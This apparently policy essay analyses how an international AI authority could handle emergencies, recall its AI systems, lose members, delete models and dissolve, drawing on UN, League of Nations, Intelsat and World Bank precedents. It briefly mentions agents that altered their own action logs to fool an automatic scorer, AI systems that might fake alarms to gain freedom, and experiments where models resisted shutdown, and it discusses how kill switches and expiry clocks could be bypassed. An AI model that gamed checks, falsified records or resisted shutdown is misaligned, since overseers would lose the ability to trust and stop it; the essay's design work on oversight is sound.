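Any rule that lowers the voting threshold or gives an officer more power in an emergency creates an incentive to declare one. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General judges whether inaction would be a security risk and also receives the power that follows from that judgment. Under the euro-area fund's rule, the two institutions that declare the emergency do not vote. The IEA relies on a measured shortfall in oil, which is harder to exaggerate than a judgment that there is danger, but an AI authority has no equally simple quantity to measure. It might use unexplained electricity consumption or the number of chips that have stopped reporting, though an operator could trigger either signal by accident and a hostile state could do so on purpose.

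The evidence for an emergency should come from equipment that the authority's AI systems cannot edit. The systems would probably be the first to notice a crisis, so drafters may want to let their alarm trigger the emergency rules, but this would let the systems influence how much freedom they had. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had altered the records of their own actions so that an automatic scorer would accept their answers. Systems able to rewrite a log to hide something could presumably also rewrite one to show an attack that never happened.

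Honest mistakes would also be common. Suppose a real emergency happens once a year, and the alarm detects 95% of real emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. There would be between three and four false alarms a year, and about four in five alarms would be false. If a second, independent body with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm, a false alarm would be confirmed about once in 27 years. However, the authority would miss about 10% of real emergencies instead of 5%, and confirmation would delay its response. These figures would not hold if both bodies relied on the same corrupted data.

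Limiting what an emergency allows would give officials less reason to invent one. For example, the emergency rule might let the officer impose a hold but not copy a model, open a site's records or change the list of keys. The rule could also cap the total number of emergency days in a year. Without a cap, an official could declare a new thirty-day emergency whenever the last one ended, and twelve declarations would cover nearly a whole year. But with a cap of 30 days, an official who had used them all on a false alarm in March would have none left for a real attack in November, and six members would have to vote for every hold until the new year.

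## Can the members recall the AI systems or dissolve the authority?

Caps and expiry dates limit an officer's emergency powers, but the members may one day also want to cancel an order they regret, recall AI systems they no longer trust, leave the authority, or dissolve it. Each of these acts needs its own rule, because each leaves something different behind. The nine-member authority might use these rules.

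| Act | Who must agree | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | Six members, since a cancellation is itself an order; nobody, if the order has expired | The systems, the authority and whatever the order has already done |
| Take the systems out of service | Any three for 48 hours, six for longer | The treaty's limits on training runs, the staff and the stored models |
| Leave | The departing member alone | An authority of eight, the leaver's debts and what the leaver has learned |
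| End the authority | Six members, or more if the treaty requires it | Buildings, chips, records and models, until somebody disposes of them |

### The reverse veto

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed sweeping economic sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. By the mid-1990s Russia and France wanted to ease the sanctions, but the United States and Britain did not. The Council lifted most of them in May 2003, after American and British troops had occupied the country.

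David Caron, an American international lawyer, had described the problem a decade earlier in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). He called it the reverse veto, in which a member uses its veto to keep a measure in force rather than to block a new one. The body then continues to act in the name of all its members, even if most of them have changed their minds. Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could include an easier voting rule for ending it.

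The Council did set a time limit on the exemption from the sanctions. In 1995 it allowed Iraq to sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but only for 180 days at a time. If the members could not agree to renew the exemption, it expired and the sanctions continued.

The drafters face the same choice about the nine-member authority's own mandate, and their decision determines which minority can prevail. If the mandate is open-ended and ending it takes six votes, any four members can keep the authority in place against the wishes of the other five. If the mandate has a sunset clause, so that it ends on a set date unless six members vote to renew it, any four members can end the authority against the wishes of the other five.

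Whether a mandate lapses unless members renew it or continues until they end it can matter more than what the members think of the authority. Suppose an authority has nine members, and each year every member has an 80% chance of wanting it to continue, independently of the other members and of its own view in earlier years. If six members must renew the mandate every year, it has a 41% chance of lasting ten years. If the mandate is open-ended and six must agree to end it, the chance is 97%. Both figures are rough, because real governments change their minds slowly and their votes in successive years would be much less independent than this.

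With a threshold of five and all nine members voting, a minority of four could not impose its view. But the gate counts a missing signature as a refusal. If one member were absent and the rest split four to four, a vote to renew would fail under a sunset clause and a vote to terminate would fail under an open-ended mandate, so the outcome would still depend on which of the two the drafters had chosen.

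A sunset clause is also harder to ignore when software enforces it. Officials whose mandate has lapsed sometimes carry on in the hope that somebody will renew it, but a software gate could refuse every order after the expiry date unless it had received a renewal with six genuine signatures. The gate would need a clock that the director's technicians cannot reset. Designers might overlook this, and the technicians could then easily get around the expiry date by turning the clock back.

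It may be best to give different powers different rules. The power to halt training runs could lapse every three years unless members renewed it, since members suffer directly when the systems misuse it. Monitoring could continue until members voted to end it, because a lapse would benefit anyone hiding a training run. Members who dislike halts could then demand something every three years in return for agreeing to renew the power to halt runs.

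### A peacekeeping force that ran out of renewals

The UN force in southern Lebanon, UNIFIL, shows how a renewal rule can end an organisation that most of its supporters wanted to keep. The Security Council created it in 1978 and renewed its mandate for nearly fifty years. Each renewal needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. In 2025 Lebanon asked for another year and the UN Secretary-General recommended it, but the United States, whose ally Israel considered the force a failure, wanted it to end.

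On 28 August 2025, three days before the mandate ran out, the Council unanimously extended it "for a final time", until 31 December 2026. The text was a compromise with the United States, which said it would support no further extension, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'*. An American veto would have ended the mandate that week, so even members that wanted the force to stay had reason to vote for sixteen more months. If the mandate had been open-ended, the United States would have needed nine votes to end it, and France, which wants the force to stay, could have vetoed the decision.

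According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025), UNIFIL's operations stop on 31 December 2026 and its troops have a year to leave. During that year they may still protect themselves, extract humanitarian workers in danger and help civilians within their means. The mission is then liquidated, with a small guard protecting the remaining staff and property. An AI authority would need a similar timetable and a list of what its systems may do after their mandate ends, such as keeping records safe but not starting inspections.

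The Council did not end Resolution 1701 of 2006, whose ceasefire terms the force monitors. The resolution has no end date, so its obligations continue without the force to check compliance. Similarly, if the nine members let their systems' mandate lapse but kept the treaty's limits on training runs, the limits would still apply, but the systems would no longer check compliance.

The members also chose the end date without knowing what conditions would be like. Another war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March 2026, and Israeli troops now occupy large parts of southern Lebanon. About 11,000 people in the occupied area depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of the country. The Council had asked to receive options by June 2026 for what would follow UNIFIL, but five weeks before the mission's end there was still no agreed plan, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL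 preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan for what comes next* (2026), an Associated Press story. France was working on a resolution for a new force.

UNIFIL must also return its positions to the Lebanese authorities, but most of the positions are in areas where Israeli forces are present and the Lebanese army is not. The handover may therefore happen only on paper, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, which cites a Defense News report. A vote to dissolve an AI authority could likewise transfer its data centres only on paper if a government already controlled them and the treaty assigned them to someone else.

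### A deadline with no consequence

Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" contains something like a sunset clause. It creates an interim arrangement, and definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2042, the members would have three years.

Five years is tight if the original Intelsat is a guide. Forethought dates the start of Intelsat's definitive negotiations to February 1969 and the resulting agreements' entry into force to February 1973. If talks again took four years, the members of an AGI project would have to begin them within a year of building AGI, when they would have much else to do.

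The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim arrangement continues, the United States keeps its 52% of the equity. Replacing the treaty would presumably be a major decision, and the United States has more than a third of the votes, so it could keep the interim terms in force by voting against every alternative. That would be a reverse veto, although the text describes the arrangement as temporary. If the arrangement lapses instead, the members may have a working AGI and no agreed rules for it.

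The treaty could settle this with a fallback. For example, the American share of the votes could drop automatically to 40%, the cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973, if members had not agreed on something else by the deadline. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate, but also a reason not to sign the treaty. The draft has no clause on how a member can leave or how the members could dissolve the project.

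### How three organisations provided for their end

Most of the difficult questions about dissolving the League of Nations had been settled before it ended in 1946. The League was founded in 1920 to keep the peace. It had 58 members at its largest and 23 by the end, according to the National WWII Museum's *‘The League is Dead. Long Live the United Nations.’* Japan, Germany and Italy had withdrawn in the 1930s. After the expulsion of the Soviet Union in 1939, the Assembly transferred its powers to the Secretary-General so that the League could continue to exist legally during the war.

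If the members of an AI authority stopped meeting, they would be tempted to let its director act for them, and the director would then command the systems. The gate would prevent this if it accepted only the members' signatures. But after a long war, there might then be no one able to give orders, including the order to close the authority.

In April 1946 the Assembly met again and resolved that the League would "cease to exist except for the sole purpose of the liquidation of its affairs". A board of liquidators took over, made decisions by majority vote and supervised the Secretary-General. Most staff had notice to leave by the end of July. The League's buildings and other property went to the United Nations, and the board set aside the shares of League members that had not joined the UN. Former members still owed the League any money they had not paid. The board closed its accounts on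 31 July 1947, fifteen months after the League ended, according to *Liquidation of League of Nations Functions* (1948).

Other treaties had also given the League tasks that somebody had to take over when it dissolved. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* dealt with which of these the United Nations should continue. An AI authority could acquire tasks in the same way, for example if governments allowed chip exports only to countries that its systems had certified. Dissolving the authority would then interrupt trade, so exporters would have a reason to keep it whatever they thought of its inspections.

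The League of Nations closed smoothly largely because a successor was ready to take its property. An AI authority might close because its members had fallen out, leaving no successor. Its liquidators would also have to guard models that several governments might want to steal, and they would rely on staff who knew they were losing their jobs.

The World Bank has rules for its own closure but has never used them. In an emergency, its executive directors may temporarily stop new loans. A majority of the member governments, holding a majority of the votes, can stop new loans permanently, and the Bank must then wind up its affairs. If they do this within six months of a government's departure, the closing rules determine that government's rights. A member therefore cannot get a better settlement by leaving just before the others close the Bank.

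That last rule would suit an AI authority, where the first member to leave might otherwise take chips or technical data before anyone had decided how to divide them. The voting rule suits it less well, because if the nine members weighted their votes by computing power, requiring a majority of those votes would let the largest host and one other big host block any closure.

In November 2000 the assembly of Intelsat's 144 member governments voted unanimously to turn the organisation into a company by transferring nearly all its assets and operations to a holding company in Bermuda, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000). The US Congress had already mandated the privatisation that year, as *Communication Breakdown* notes. The other rich members also needed Intelsat less by then. Fibre-optic cables and rival satellites competed with it, and its rules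 against charging different prices stopped it from raising prices in poorer countries to make up the loss.

The treaty organisation kept its name, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, but took a new acronym, ITSO. According to ITSO, it has 149 member states and oversees the company's duty to serve the whole world. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5 05.19.2025* (2025), its Director General complained that the company had refused to use the agreed funding formula and had paid an arbitrary, much lower amount, leaving the organisation "hamstrung". He is a party to that dispute, but in ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) the members were still looking for ways to secure a minimum payment. They had kept their assembly and their votes but given up the satellites, and they then depended on the company they were meant to supervise. An AI authority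 that sold its systems to a company and kept a council to oversee them would probably end up in much the same position.

### What a departing member takes with it

Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, a member can withdraw at any time by written notice, effective the day the Bank receives it. An AI authority could hardly allow this. If its systems found an undeclared training run on a Saturday, the host government could resign before the council met, and the systems would have no right to remain in its data centres that evening.

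A one-year notice period, with inspections continuing throughout, would stop a member from leaving to finish a particular run. It would not stop a government willing to break the treaty, and after the year the other members could no longer inspect that country. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

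Departures also make a fixed threshold harder to meet. If the gate always requires six signatures, all the remaining members must sign every order once three have left. After a fourth departure, only five members remain, so nobody can command the systems, and they follow their default rule indefinitely. The treaty could instead require two thirds of the remaining members, which means six of eight, five of seven, four of six and four of five. But somebody would then have to change the threshold in the gate, and enough members must remain to sign that change under the old rule.

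The members could sign those changes in advance. At its founding, the authority could give the gate a schedule listing the threshold for each number of members from nine down to three. It could also specify what evidence the gate will accept that a member has left, so that a faction can't remove its opponents' keys just by claiming that they have left.

A member that leaves also takes its knowledge with it. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. A similar rule would make an AI authority more attractive to join, but it would also help a member that left to build a system of its own. After ten years on the council, a government also knows which signs lead the systems to flag a possible data centre and how often they miss one. It may also know where its rivals keep their computers. The remaining members could change their tests after each departure, but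 the leaver would keep anything it had learned about where those computers are.

### Deleting a model

The League's liquidators could count its buildings and furniture, but a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. An authority can therefore destroy every copy it knows about and still have no proof that none exists elsewhere. Suppose that 200 engineers and contractors have had access to readable weights over the years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having kept a copy. The chance that at least one did is 18%.

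Encryption makes it easier to put every copy of the weights out of use. If the weights are readable only inside sealed processors, destroying the decryption key makes every encrypted copy useless, including any that a thief already has. The members do not need to trust one another completely. If the key is split into nine shares, one per member, and six are needed to rebuild it, the weights are unrecoverable once any four members have destroyed their shares, even if the other five secretly keep theirs.

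By the same arithmetic, four members can destroy a model that the other five want to keep, without any vote and even after the council has voted to preserve it. If four shares were enough to rebuild the key, six members would have to destroy their shares to make a model unrecoverable, but any four could secretly restore a model that the council had voted to delete.

The processors that run the model hold the key while they run it, so members would also have to erase or destroy those processors. Even then, a member can train a second model on the answers of the first, a technique called distillation. A government that had quietly saved several years of the authority's reports and replies might produce a weaker imitation, which would survive deletion of the original.

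Deleting a recalled system immediately is sometimes unwise. If the members recalled it because it misbehaved, investigators will want to examine it, which they can't do once it is deleted. The council could lock the weights for two years before destroying them, but during that time six members could switch the system back on.

Chips are easier to count than copies of an AI system, but they are always on some country's territory. Suppose "Intelsat for AGI" closed and its members divided the chips in proportion to equity, and suppose the half outside the United States were in the other eight founding countries.

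| | Share of the equity | Share of the computing on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 50% |
| The other eight founders | 15% | 50% |
| Later investors and countries in good standing | 33% | 0% |

The last group would own a third of the computing and host none of it. It would have to persuade the eight smaller founders to ship most of their chips abroad, or to pay for them. The eight might well decline, because ending the project would also lift the ban on training frontier models outside it, and every government would want chips. If a treaty lets chips run only under signed rules, the members could require the chips to lock when the authority closes. That would prevent a sudden race, but it would make billions of dollars' worth of equipment useless, so members would be tempted to remove the lock before the authority closed.

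Another model is UNIFIL, whose troops will take home the equipment their own countries supplied, while the UN disposes of the rest. If the members of an AI authority lent it chips from their own data centres, nobody would need to divide the chips when the authority dissolved. But each member could also withdraw its chips during a dispute.

### A kill switch for every founder

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres. A single honest government could then stop an American takeover, even if the United States had won over all the others.

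A switch that stops a takeover can also stop ordinary work, so each founder gains power over the rest. Suppose a stop costs the project $50 million a day, and members bear the loss in proportion to their equity. The eight smaller founders hold 15% between them, so a stop costs each of them a little under $1 million a day on average, while it costs the United States $26 million. A smaller founder that threatened a ten-day stop would risk about $9 million to inflict a $260 million loss on the United States, and could ask for large concessions in return for not using the switch. The threat would be most valuable when a rival project was close behind.

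A government that did this would make enemies of its allies, and several of the founders depend on the United States for their defence. That may deter extortion over small matters, but it would also deter the founders from using the switch when they had a good reason.

The plan has no rule for restarting the project after a stop. Restarting is not on its list of major decisions, and if it counts as an ordinary one, the United States can use its majority to order it alone. The founder that stopped the project could then press the switch again, and the two governments could repeat this until one of them gave in. If restarting required the agreement of two thirds of the founders, one founder could stop the project and four could keep it stopped.

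The switch also has to work if the government it is meant to restrain tries to disable it. A host planning a takeover controls the buildings, and its engineers could disconnect the switches first. A switch that sends a stop signal cannot stop the machines once somebody cuts the cable. The machines could instead need fresh permission every few hours, so that cutting the cable would stop them when the last permission expired. This works like a sunset clause and has the same weakness, since a storm or a software fault could also stop the machines.

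As with chip rules that expire, the number of members who must give the permission determines how many can stop the machines by refusing. Requiring six of the nine removes most of the opportunity for extortion but weakens the protection, because a host that had won over five others could keep the machines running.

Stopping the machines does not delete the weights. A host that already had a readable copy could move it to other computers, and the United States has far more computers outside the project than any other founder. The switches are therefore of little use unless encryption prevents the host from getting a readable copy.

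### What members must hold for a recall to work

Some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, including those in Schlatter (2026), *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, but models differ widely. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cautions that such tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. A recall should therefore work without the systems' cooperation. Members would need control over something physical for each kind of recall, and that control can weaken even if nobody votes to give it up.

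| Decision | What members need | How it can weaken over the years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | A signature check at the switch that carries out the order | Technicians add quicker routes that bypass the check |
| Take the systems out of service | Controls over power or permission at every site, independent of the AI systems | The AI systems come to manage the power supply and the doors |
| Delete a model | Shares of its key, and no readable copies | Engineers make copies for backups and repairs |
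| End the authority | Inspectors, records and analysts of their own | People retire and nobody replaces them |

Regular tests can catch most technical decay. Once a quarter, delegates could choose a data centre at random and stop the systems there for a day without warning the secretariat. Even if the same site were chosen every time, it would lose only about 1% of the year, and a large training run is unlikely to finish in a day. The test would show whether the switch still worked and which other machinery stopped with it.

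The harm done by using a working switch may be harder to control. Suppose that leaving dangerous systems on is at first twenty times as bad as stopping safe ones, so members should act on about a 5% chance of danger. Ten years later, the authority relies on its systems for nearly every inspection, and a stop does ten times as much harm as it did at first. Leaving dangerous systems on is now only twice as bad as stopping safe ones, so members should wait until the chance of danger reaches a third, even though the switch works as well as it did at first.

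Intelsat's members could give up their satellites partly because they had cables and rival satellites as alternatives. Members of an AI authority may have no alternative, and "Intelsat for AGI" is designed to leave them without one, since they would agree not to train frontier models of their own. The villagers who depend on UNIFIL's convoys are in a similar position, because the Security Council has ended the mandate without finding anyone else to escort them.

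Human inspectors are the alternative to the AI systems that an AI authority could most easily keep. Suppose it starts with 200 inspectors who can check 60 data centres in a month. If the number falls to 20, the same work takes ten months, and a recall would leave most sites unchecked for about the first five months. To prevent this, people could inspect five randomly chosen sites every month without the systems' help. Each site would get a human inspection about once a year, and the inspectors could compare their findings with the systems' findings.

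Every year some finance ministry would ask why the authority was paying people to repeat work that its systems did faster. The treaty could fix the number of human inspections and require six votes to reduce it, so any four members could protect the inspectors' budget. A reverse veto would be useful here because it would keep the posts filled. People who mostly repeat a machine's work may still lose the skill to do it alone, and the council should expect to discover any such loss during the quarterly stops.
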